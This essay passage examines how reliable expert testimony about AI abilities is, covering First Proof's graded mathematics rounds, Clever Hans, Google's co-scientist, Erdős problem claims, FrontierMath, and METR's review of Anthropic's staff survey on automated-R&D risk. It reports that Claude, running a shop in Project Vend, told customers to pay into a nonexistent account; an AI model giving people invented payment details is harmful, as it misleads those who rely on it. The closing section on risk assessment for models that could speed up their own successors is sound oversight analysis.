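Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, was one of the assessors that year. His group had spent a decade trying to determine the structure of a protein from a single-celled organism. They had X-ray data, but X-ray measurements lose part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape. A nearly correct model of the protein can supply the missing part. Lupas told *Nature* that AlphaFold's prediction "gave us our structure in half an hour".

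Lupas's report alone would have been quite strong evidence that AlphaFold could get a protein's shape right at least once, since a badly wrong prediction wouldn't have fitted the X-ray data. But a reader couldn't have known whether this protein was a lucky case. The blind scores showed that it wasn't, because AlphaFold did about as well as a laboratory on at least half of the proteins in the contest. Lupas also said that the technology would change medicine, research and bioengineering. CASP couldn't test that claim, since it measured only the accuracy of the shapes.

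### First Proof's informal first round

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians tried something similar for research mathematics. *First Proof* (2026) set out ten questions from their own work. The mathematicians had proved the answers but never published them, and they put encrypted solutions online. Anyone could try the questions for a week before they released the decryption key.

The questions were fixed and new, but the participants decided almost everything else. The rules excluded mathematical help from people, but the organisers didn't enforce them or grade the answers. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, estimated that AI had solved around six to eight of the problems (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

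In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI is unusually frank about how it produced its entry. It submitted answers to all ten problems and thought at least five were very likely correct. It had also expected a sixth, on Problem 2, to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

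The model was also still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that it first solved two problems, later solved Problem 6, and solved Problem 4 two days after that. The five solutions therefore came from several versions of the model, and no single version is known to have solved all five. Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes the project's aim as finding out whether AI systems can solve such problems on their own. OpenAI's entry can't settle that, and the company said its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

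### The graded rounds

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight and have a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies for several months, and a human expert checked each solution. Each system had to use publicly available models, and the organisers published the prompts, logs, costs and referee reports. Nature called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

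The referees saw the answers under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They could rate an answer essentially flawless, recommend minor revisions, recommend major revisions, or reject it. An answer passed if it was rated essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers asked whether the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make the correction without anyone checking it again.

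The third round, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and kept the same basic design. The table gives the number of problems passed and the total cost, where First Proof (2026) or the June report states it.

| Round | System | Passed, out of ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Princeton Momus | 1 | $1,014 |
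| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | Humanize | 0 | About $2,000 |

UCLA Moonshot is a scaffold around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and it passed the same five problems as the plain model at 41 times the cost. Its principal investigators include Terence Tao, who later described First Proof as an independent assessment. Momus did badly partly because a technical fault corrupted its run. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and all of its answers contained major errors.

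OpenAI's models went from five passes to seven, but *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. A model with a constant 60% chance of passing each problem would still gain two or more passes from one round to the next about a quarter of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the fall in cost.

Before the test, the June contributors also wrote down how hard they thought their problems were. Some said how long the proof had taken them or would take a graduate student.

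| Problem | Contributors' account of the effort | Systems that passed, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
| 5, random processes | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6, lattices | Four to five months, for two people | 2 |
| 10, operator algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |

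ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed Problem 6 for $11, but no system made substantial progress on Problem 4. Experts giving testimony often convey how impressive a result is by saying how long it would have taken them, but in this small sample, that was a poor guide to what the models could do.

The results don't give a success rate for ordinary research questions. The contributors looked for problems that resist standard methods. They discarded only two candidates after the April trial on leading models, both because the answer followed quickly from published work, so the trial probably had a modest effect on the selection. The limit on length makes the set easier by excluding anything that needs a long proof.

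### Disputes over marking

The referees' verdicts were less straightforward than the totals suggest. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. Its team reports in *ProofCouncil* (2026) that it solved six of the other nine problems, against four for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. On all ten, the scores were six and five. Abouzaid and colleagues found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed Problem 6, since it had done at least as well as its base model on every other problem. First Proof announced in October that ProofCouncil's nine passes were two more than before, which implies seven in June. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the number as "six or seven".

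Credit to other mathematicians caused a sharper dispute. The organisers had told referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its citations. So the geometry answers that copied from Richard Schwartz's paper passed, although the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately. The answers were anonymous, but one reviewer still had a personal stake in the citations. That reviewer, whose identity the report says readers can deduce, found it "pretty shocking" that another answer cited older papers on the subject but not "mine".

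All three referees recommended a pass for ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3, even though it was incomplete, because the mathematics was correct and new. The problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for some values of the form 2/k, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The human solution doesn't cover every p either, as it proves the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

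Referees didn't always agree, and evaluations have handled disagreement differently. First Proof's editors read all the reports and issued a single decision. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which describes an automatic proof checker, left out the answers on which referees disagreed. In *RMA* (2026), at least three experts judged each set of answers to a first-round problem without knowing which systems had produced them. An answer was marked correct or incorrect only if the experts were unanimous, and inconclusive otherwise. Each rule is defensible, but the same answers can get different scores depending on the rule.

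Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, measure such disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

The researchers, most of them at the evaluation company Forum AI, interviewed experts about how they judge AI-written news answers, then turned the experts' reasoning into written standards. Two experts applied the standards to new examples. On a scale where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, they scored 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality, and 0.72 on neutrality. Written standards can evidently make expert judgement fairly consistent, although the company has an interest in showing that its method works.

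In October, First Proof scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, each from −1 to 1. An average of at least 0.5 for correctness counted as a pass, and a blank answer scored zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises a system's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and passed three of the other five. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and passed seven. In this tiny sample, Siege's answers were therefore no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, even though Siege declined half the problems. The separate attribution scores also quantify the complaint about credit. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations.

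This marking takes a lot of expert time. Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". AI answers tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports a later run of its own system on the October problems, in which a language model compared the results with the published answers. This takes far less expert time, but it checks whether the system reached the right statement, and the paper states that it is not a review of the proofs.

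### Paid projects and long real tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) counted how often human judges rated an agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. At the time, this was useful evidence against claims that agents could already replace freelancers.

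In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. In 13 months, the best score had risen from one project in 40 to about two in five, so the first figure is far out of date as a limit on AI. Anthropic has an interest in reporting a high score, but outsiders designed the index. In the same table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 both score about 21%, so results depend heavily on the choice of model, even among recent systems.

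Some tasks are too long or too messy for a large test. In open-world evaluations, researchers give an AI system a long task in the real world, run it once or a few times, and study the results closely. Anthropic's Project Vend (2025) is one example. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. The shop lost money. Claude sold some items below cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. A test that recorded only the loss would have missed most of this, and few test designers would have thought to check for an invented payment account.

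An open-world evaluation resembles a careful individual report in that a single run can't provide a success rate and the people who study it choose which events to describe. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare close studies of particular settings to medical case reports, and benchmarks to laboratory results. They think decision-makers also need something like epidemiology, which would follow many people using AI in ordinary work. They propose having large panels of people use commercial systems on realistic tasks, because people differ widely in how they phrase requests, adapt the output or give up. The paper has no results yet.

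### When a report becomes a test

Four features of these projects make the difference between a report and a test, and a single user can adopt all of them.

| Evidence | Questions fixed beforehand | All attempts disclosed | Blind marking | Named model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers's report in May | Partly, all from one paper | A detailed narrative | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's entry in February | Yes | No | No | No |
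| First Proof, June and October | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fixing the questions in advance prevents people from deciding afterwards which ones count. This works best when someone other than the user chooses them, since a user who knows a model well can pick problems that suit it.

Disclosing all attempts lets readers calculate a success rate, as the public record of failed attempts on Erdős problems does. OpenAI's October release of mathematical results does so only partly, because most of the prompts are missing. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, although by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

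Blind marking stops a referee from favouring a famous system or being harsher on a disliked one. It is never perfect, because style can reveal the author. METR acknowledges that its maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written patches, because their projects had already accepted those patches.

Naming the model version lets others repeat the work and see when the result is out of date. "I asked ChatGPT" could refer to any of several products with very different abilities. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the exact models and, for two of the systems, the effort setting.

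A test with all four features is hard to reuse, because publishing everything lets future models train on the answers. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but keep their questions secret, so the test can be reused, but outsiders have to trust the company. First Proof publishes everything, so it requires ten new problems each time.

In summer 2026, First Proof also planned an informal experiment in which the public could try a few unpublished problems with any AI system. The organisers didn't intend to verify the results, but they asked each participant for a complete transcript, including every human contribution, and a record of the computing used. Providing these would take a user a few minutes and would answer most of the questions that readers couldn't settle about OpenAI's entry in February.

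## The track record: testimony that claimed too much and too little

Few reports are designed as tests, but later events sometimes show whether they were right. In three well-known cases, respected observers gave a system more credit than it deserved, and in five others, experts expected too little. The oldest case, about a horse, is still the best documented.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 crowds gathered in a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for four years and charged no admission. Hans added fractions, told the time, and spelled words by tapping the row and place of each letter on a chart.

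Thirteen people investigated, including the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They met on 11 and 12 September for more than four hours each day. On the first day, individual members watched von Osten's head, eyes and each hand while Busch watched him as a whole. In their joint report, they ruled out tricks, as well as any then-known kind of unintentional signal. Stumpf later insisted that the commission had never said the horse could think. Others did say so, including the zoologist Karl Möbius, who declared in a newspaper that Hans could count and do arithmetic.

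Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials. In *Clever Hans*, he describes alternating between questions the questioner could answer and questions the questioner could not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner didn't know | Correct when the questioner knew |
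|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw a tiny change in the questioner's posture, which people made without knowing it when the count reached the right number. Once Pfungst learned to make these movements deliberately, he could get any answer he liked without asking a question.

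The commission had tried something similar, but only five times. Mr Schillings, a supporter of the horse, gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who didn't know the number, then came in and asked Hans to do a calculation with it. Hans nearly always just tapped the original number. The commission thought a badly worded instruction might explain this, and it had no matching series of ordinary questions to compare with the failures. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which impressed the commission. That was good evidence against a secret code, but most of the strangers knew the answers and could give the signal themselves.

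Von Osten seems to have been sincere. When Hans first failed with the blinders on, von Osten was astonished and furious with the horse, but the next day he believed in Hans as firmly as ever. Dr Grabow, a member of the commission, later reported many successes with questioners who didn't know the answer. Pfungst couldn't assess them because Grabow hadn't adequately described the conditions. Stumpf concluded that "statements based solely upon memory, without specific report of experimental conditions, prove nothing".

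### Google's co-scientist and the missing tails

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, also tested a system on a question he could already answer. He studies phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can build their own heads but lack genes for tails. Yet they appear in many species of bacteria, and Penadés's team had spent years finding out how they spread.

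Google was looking for scientists to try its co-scientist, a set of language models that propose and rank hypotheses. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés's colleague Tiago Costa says that he asked the first question, about another way bacteria exchange DNA. The system returned five hypotheses that impressed him, but testing even the best one would have taken months. Penadés then suggested asking about cf-PICIs, because the team already had unpublished experimental results on them.

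In February 2025 Penadés told the BBC that the system had reached his team's conclusion in 48 hours. He was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. According to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, the hypothesis was unique to the team and "had not been published anywhere else". He said the system's other four suggestions also made sense, and that his team was now working on one they had never considered. "I feel this will change science, definitely," he said.

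Part of the answer had been public for two years. The team's own paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), gives it in the title, and the abstract states that cf-PICIs need only phage tails to form complete particles. The system also had a good guide to the earlier research. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the research question, the introduction to the team's new paper and the list of references.

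The unpublished part was where the tails could come from. A cf-PICI normally becomes active when a particular "helper" phage infects the cell. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025) proposes that the heads can also join tails from other phages, which would let the DNA reach distantly related bacteria. Penadés said on the podcast that the team had wrongly assumed for years that whatever came out of an infected cell was already a complete particle. In fact, heads without tails escape and pick up loose tails outside.

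The co-scientist suggested checking whether the heads interact with tails from different phages. It also pointed to the two proteins, called the adapter and the connector, that determine which tails fit. But Penadés said it hadn't described how the heads and tails come together, and that many of the new concepts in the team's paper were missing from its output.

So the system did find a good next step that specialists had missed, at least while they held the wrong assumption. That is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than solving a decade-old problem from scratch. The BBC's headline also compares two days spent on a hypothesis with years spent on both finding and proving one, as the article explains further down. And because Penadés knew the answer, he could tell at once that the first of the five suggestions was right. Costa didn't know the answer to his question, as is usual for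 a scientist who asks for help.

Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper". But the original version of the story was still being repeated in July 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* opened its retelling with a result that was unpublished and "known only inside his lab". That is accurate for the full result, but it doesn't indicate that the tails were already in print.

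Penadés had no obvious reason to hide a paper that anyone could look up, and scientists can lose track of what they have made public. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer contributed a supposedly unpublished result to the first round of First Proof. He had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, and an internet archive still had a copy.

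### Ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems

One evening in October 2025, the Columbia mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems when he saw Problem 339, which looked too easy to be open. In the past he would have searched Google for an old solution, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

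eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. Listing a problem as open on his website means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

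Sawhney and Sellke had done the searching and knew what they had found. Weil, passing on their result, changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which turned a statement about a website into one about all of mathematics. His position at OpenAI may have made the stronger claim more attractive, but Barreto and Price, who had no such position, made the same mistake two months later with Problem 333.

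The row overshadowed how useful the models were for searching the literature. By February 2026 AI had helped to move about 100 problems into the website's solved column, Scientific American reports, mostly by finding old results. Google's Gemini solved one by finding an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose author hadn't realised it answered Erdős's question. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human help. Someone who read "solved" as "newly proved" could therefore have overestimated the number of original proofs many times over. But Andrew Sutherland of MIT thought it was a mistake to call the models just a search engine, since one had helped him find a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

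### Lee Sedol before the match with AlphaGo

In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. Beforehand, he had studied the games from the previous October in which AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and he thought its play was well below his own. He predicted that he would win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, but AlphaGo won 4–1.

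Lee had probably judged those October games correctly. DeepMind later published ratings for both versions on the Elo scale, where a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The October version was rated 3,144 and the March version 3,739. A widely used list rated Lee at about 3,500. DeepMind tied its scale to results against human players, so the figures should be roughly comparable. Against the October version, Lee would have won about 89% of games and had about a 90% chance of winning 5–0 or 4–1.

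But DeepMind had kept improving the program for five months. By DeepMind's ratings, the October version would have won only about 3% of games against the version Lee faced. Lee was a superb judge of Go and had the records of every formal game against Fan Hui, but he had no information about how fast the program was improving, and he couldn't work that out from his skill at the game.

### Douglas Hofstadter's nonsense questions

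Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tested GPT-3 with his colleague David Bender by asking it absurd questions. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date in 2016. In an essay for *The Economist* in June 2022, Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

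Within days, a programmer on the forum LessWrong tried Hofstadter's questions again with an added instruction to answer real questions normally and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then generally picked out the nonsense, so it could tell the two kinds of question apart much better than Hofstadter's transcript suggested.

Hofstadter had mistaken what GPT-3 did by default for the limit of what it could do. A model trained to continue text tends to follow a question with something that looks like an answer, because answers usually follow questions. His examples were still a fair warning to ordinary users, most of whom would never have thought to add such an instruction. They could show how the product behaved when asked a plain question, but not that it was unable to recognise nonsense. Neither set of prompts could settle whether it understood anything in a deeper sense.

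A year later, in an interview in the summer of 2023, Hofstadter said that the progress of AI had shaken some of his core beliefs, and that it frightened him and was on his mind almost constantly. But that same summer he also published an essay in *The Atlantic* complaining about a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice. His alarm, like his earlier scorn, was one person's reaction to what he had seen. It is good evidence that a well-known sceptic had changed his mind, but it doesn't measure what the models could do.

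### What mathematicians said about FrontierMath

When Epoch AI launched its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it published comments from several leading mathematicians who had looked at sample problems. Terence Tao called them extremely challenging and thought they would resist AI for at least several years. Timothy Gowers said that getting even one right was well beyond what AI could do at the time. The leading models solved under 2% of the benchmark at launch.

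Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the questions. The version of o3 that it later released scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Even 10% within six months was much faster progress than people would have expected from Tao's remark. Epoch AI then added the much harder Tier 4. Less than two years after the benchmark's launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier, according to OpenAI.

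The mathematicians had assessed the problems without watching a model work on them. Tao thought that, in the near term, someone who wasn't an expert in the area would need a combination of AI and algebra software to solve them. The mathematicians were highly qualified to judge how hard a problem would be for a person, but a model may have been trained on an obscure paper containing the relevant theorem, or may try dozens of approaches, or may compute enough examples to guess the answer. FrontierMath answers are checked by computer, so a correct guess gets full credit.

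The comments also covered less than the headlines implied. Epoch AI later explained that about a quarter of the problems were at the level of an olympiad or an undergraduate course. A system could therefore score 25% with little progress on the kind of problem that had impressed the mathematicians, although that defence no longer holds given the Tier 4 result.

### Andrej Karpathy and coding agents

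In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot. He wrote nearly all of it by hand, with some help from autocomplete. He had tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents several times and found them unhelpful on balance, possibly because his code was so unlike their training data. In an interview that month, he said that AI agents still lacked important abilities, such as learning continually from experience, and that solving these problems would take about a decade.

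His view of coding agents changed within weeks. In January 2026 he described going from about 80% manual coding and autocomplete in November to about 80% agents in December. He considered this the biggest change in how he worked in about two decades of programming. In February he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since.

Karpathy never withdrew his October report, and the February post implies that he still thought it was accurate. Earlier in 2025, METR had found that experienced programmers were slower when they used AI, so his experience was not unusual. But the report became outdated within two months, when better models came out in late November and December, and it would have badly misled anyone who used it as a guide to 2026.

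The decade estimate is harder to score, because Karpathy was talking about agents that could do the job of a human employee, and an agent that writes code well may still forget everything it learned last week. Even in January he warned that agents made subtle conceptual errors, like a hasty junior programmer, and needed careful watching. His later enthusiasm is also hard to interpret. The models improved while he was learning to use them, and he changed the kind of work he did, so we can't tell from his account how much of the change came from each.

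### Tao's "one-off" and the unit distance conjecture

By March 2026, people using AI had solved a few Erdős problems with the model doing nearly all of the work, but then these solutions stopped coming. Tao told Patel that this was "not for lack of trying", and that the burst of unaided solutions seemed like "this one-off thing". He had much more evidence than Hofstadter did, including the sweeps of the whole list of open problems.

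Scientific American, too, had written in February that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". Sutherland warned in the same article that mathematicians who had used only earlier models didn't yet appreciate how helpful the new ones were.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives at least about

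n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs is only slightly more than proportional to n. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. For large enough n, these beat any grid.

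Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, but Quanta still calls the model's proof the first historically significant one from an AI model.

Tao's "one-off" remark held up for about two months. But he had added that the next big advance in models might bring a few more solutions, and in the same interview he had described something quite close to what happened. He expected that AI might "get lucky" with some of the most prestigious problems, through "some backdoor" that everyone else had missed, and that this would get a lot of publicity. Quoting only the "one-off" remark makes him look much more wrong than he was.

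Tao was wrong because his evidence came from systems that people outside the companies could use or had heard about, and OpenAI hadn't released the model that disproved the conjecture. He couldn't have learned what that model could do from more attempts with the ones available in March.

### Where the errors fall

Sorting the eight cases by kind of claim gives a fairly clear pattern.

| Kind of claim | Case | What proved wrong or out of date | Source of the error |
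|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The commission on Clever Hans | Nobody was giving the horse signals | Too few trials with questioners who didn't know the answer |
| Novelty | Penadés on the co-scientist | None of the answer was in print | An earlier paper by his own team |
| Novelty | Weil on ten Erdős problems | Nobody had solved them | A change of wording in the retelling |
| Limit, as a forecast | Lee Sedol on AlphaGo | It would win at most one game | Games played by an older version |
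| Limit | Hofstadter on GPT-3 | It couldn't recognise nonsense | One style of prompt |
| Limit, as a forecast | Tao and Gowers on FrontierMath | The problems would hold out for years | Difficulty judged by human standards |
| Limit | Karpathy on coding agents | They were unhelpful for serious work | Better models within weeks |
| Limit, with a hedge | Tao on unaided solutions | They looked like a one-off | A new, unreleased model |

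In all three cases of overstatement, the witnesses saw correct answers but were mistaken about where they came from. Hans tapped the correct number, the co-scientist's first hypothesis matched the experiments, and the papers that GPT-5 found did solve the problems. People can often recognise a correct answer easily and still miss its source, which may be a movement too small to notice or a paper that nobody present remembers.

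Claims of novelty and claims about limits also share a logical weakness. "Nobody has solved this before" covers every paper ever written, and "the model can't do this" covers every prompt, setting and budget. One counterexample refutes either claim, but no later discovery can refute a well-checked claim that something exists. This difference may explain the pattern better than any general tendency of experts to be gullible about some things and stubborn about others.

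In these cases, having made only a few attempts or used old models only partly explains why people underrated AI. Hofstadter relied on one way of asking, and Lee Sedol on an old version. But the mathematicians who commented on FrontierMath hadn't based their forecasts on attempts, Karpathy had used the current agents on a serious project, and Tao knew about attempts on the entire list of open problems. More careful prompting would have helped Hofstadter and probably nobody else. The other four judgements were mostly reasonable for the systems or problems the witnesses had seen, but they went wrong when the witnesses or their readers applied them to a later system.

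The pattern also leaves out claims about effects, where errors may be just as common. Only a randomized trial showed that the programmers in METR's first study were wrong about their own speed. No overlooked paper could have exposed their mistake overnight, the way Bloom's reply exposed the one in Weil's post. The people who praised GPT-5 before its launch don't fit the pattern either, since they may have correctly described a preview that differed from the released product. Novelty claims may make up most of the famous overstatements partly because they are the easiest to refute in public.

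### Why famous mistakes give no error rate

These cases are well known because somebody turned out to be wrong. People rarely retell accurate testimony, such as a mathematician's correct report that a model had found an old paper. These cases are therefore a selected sample, like the successes that companies announce.

Suppose that a fraction e of all public claims about AI are mistaken, and that people are r times as likely to remember a mistaken claim as a correct one. The share of mistakes among the claims they remember is

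er / (er + 1 − e).

If 5% of claims are wrong and mistakes are 20 times as memorable as correct claims, 51% of the remembered claims will be wrong. If 20% are wrong and mistakes are five times as memorable, the share is 56%. Someone who recalls about as many wrong claims as correct ones therefore can't tell from that whether witnesses are wrong 5% or 20% of the time. The eight cases here are even more selective, because each was included for being wrong.

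The balance between overstatement and understatement is no more informative. AI has been improving quickly, so almost any statement about what it can't do will eventually look foolish, even if it was accurate at the time. Optimistic forecasts are harder to refute because many have distant dates or none. A count of refuted claims will therefore include too many from pessimists as long as progress continues, though new refutations would start to come from optimists if it stalled.

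A fairer method is to check everything a witness predicted on one occasion, including the parts that nobody quotes. Tao's March interview can be checked this way on a small scale. Patel reminded him of his 2023 prediction that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author if used correctly, and Tao was pleased with how it had held up. His suggestion that the unaided solutions were a one-off was proved wrong by May. His hedge about better models proved right, and so did his guess that a prestigious problem might be solved by an unexpected route.

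He also predicted that after such a success, people would try the same tools on their own favourite problems and again succeed only 1% or 2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate on Bloom's list is close to that, and OpenAI's October release did somewhat better, but neither list was a sample of mathematicians' favourite problems.

That is a good record for a few months in a fast-moving field, and much better than the "one-off" remark would suggest. But it covers only one interview with an unusually careful witness, and the people scoring it already know what happened. To measure an error rate, someone would have to record many claims as people make them, note the model version and a date by which each claim can be judged, and then score all of them, including the dull ones.

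## When safety decisions rest on staff reports

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide how dangerous its newest model was before it could find out whether its staff's opinions of the model were right. The company publishes Risk Reports, which describe what its models might do and rate the dangers. That month it judged that there was a very low chance that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. It concentrated on AI research, which it knows best and treats as an early indicator for other fields. A model that could do that work might help build its own successors faster.

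Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The fullest public account of that survey is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026.

### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

The question METR considered most important was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The result would have been just as unanimous if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%. A larger sample wouldn't have solved this problem. METR rated the small number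 of respondents a minor issue and the coarse answers a significant one.

Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR dropped the objection in a second version, but only because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

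Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the exercise could only reduce the number of worrying answers. Following up is sensible when people may have misread a question, but anyone who gave a reassuring answer because they misread it kept that answer. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form, although the summaries it received showed no sign of strong pressure.

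The survey's wording leaned the same way. The survey opened by telling respondents that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter protections, "out or in". The key question appeared in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR doubted that staff could have answered well even with neutral wording, because its developer trial had shown how badly programmers judge AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that people who hadn't used a model for long could estimate the most it might achieve.

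The argument also had a gap, because even if all 16 employees had correctly said that the model couldn't replace a researcher, it might still have made research go much faster. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results, while people only choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which helped but weren't enough. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

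Much of that outside evidence didn't exist in February. Months of harmless public use can reassure people about a model already on sale, but a company has no such evidence when it is deciding whether to release a model, or when only its own staff use the model.

### What eight times as much code implies

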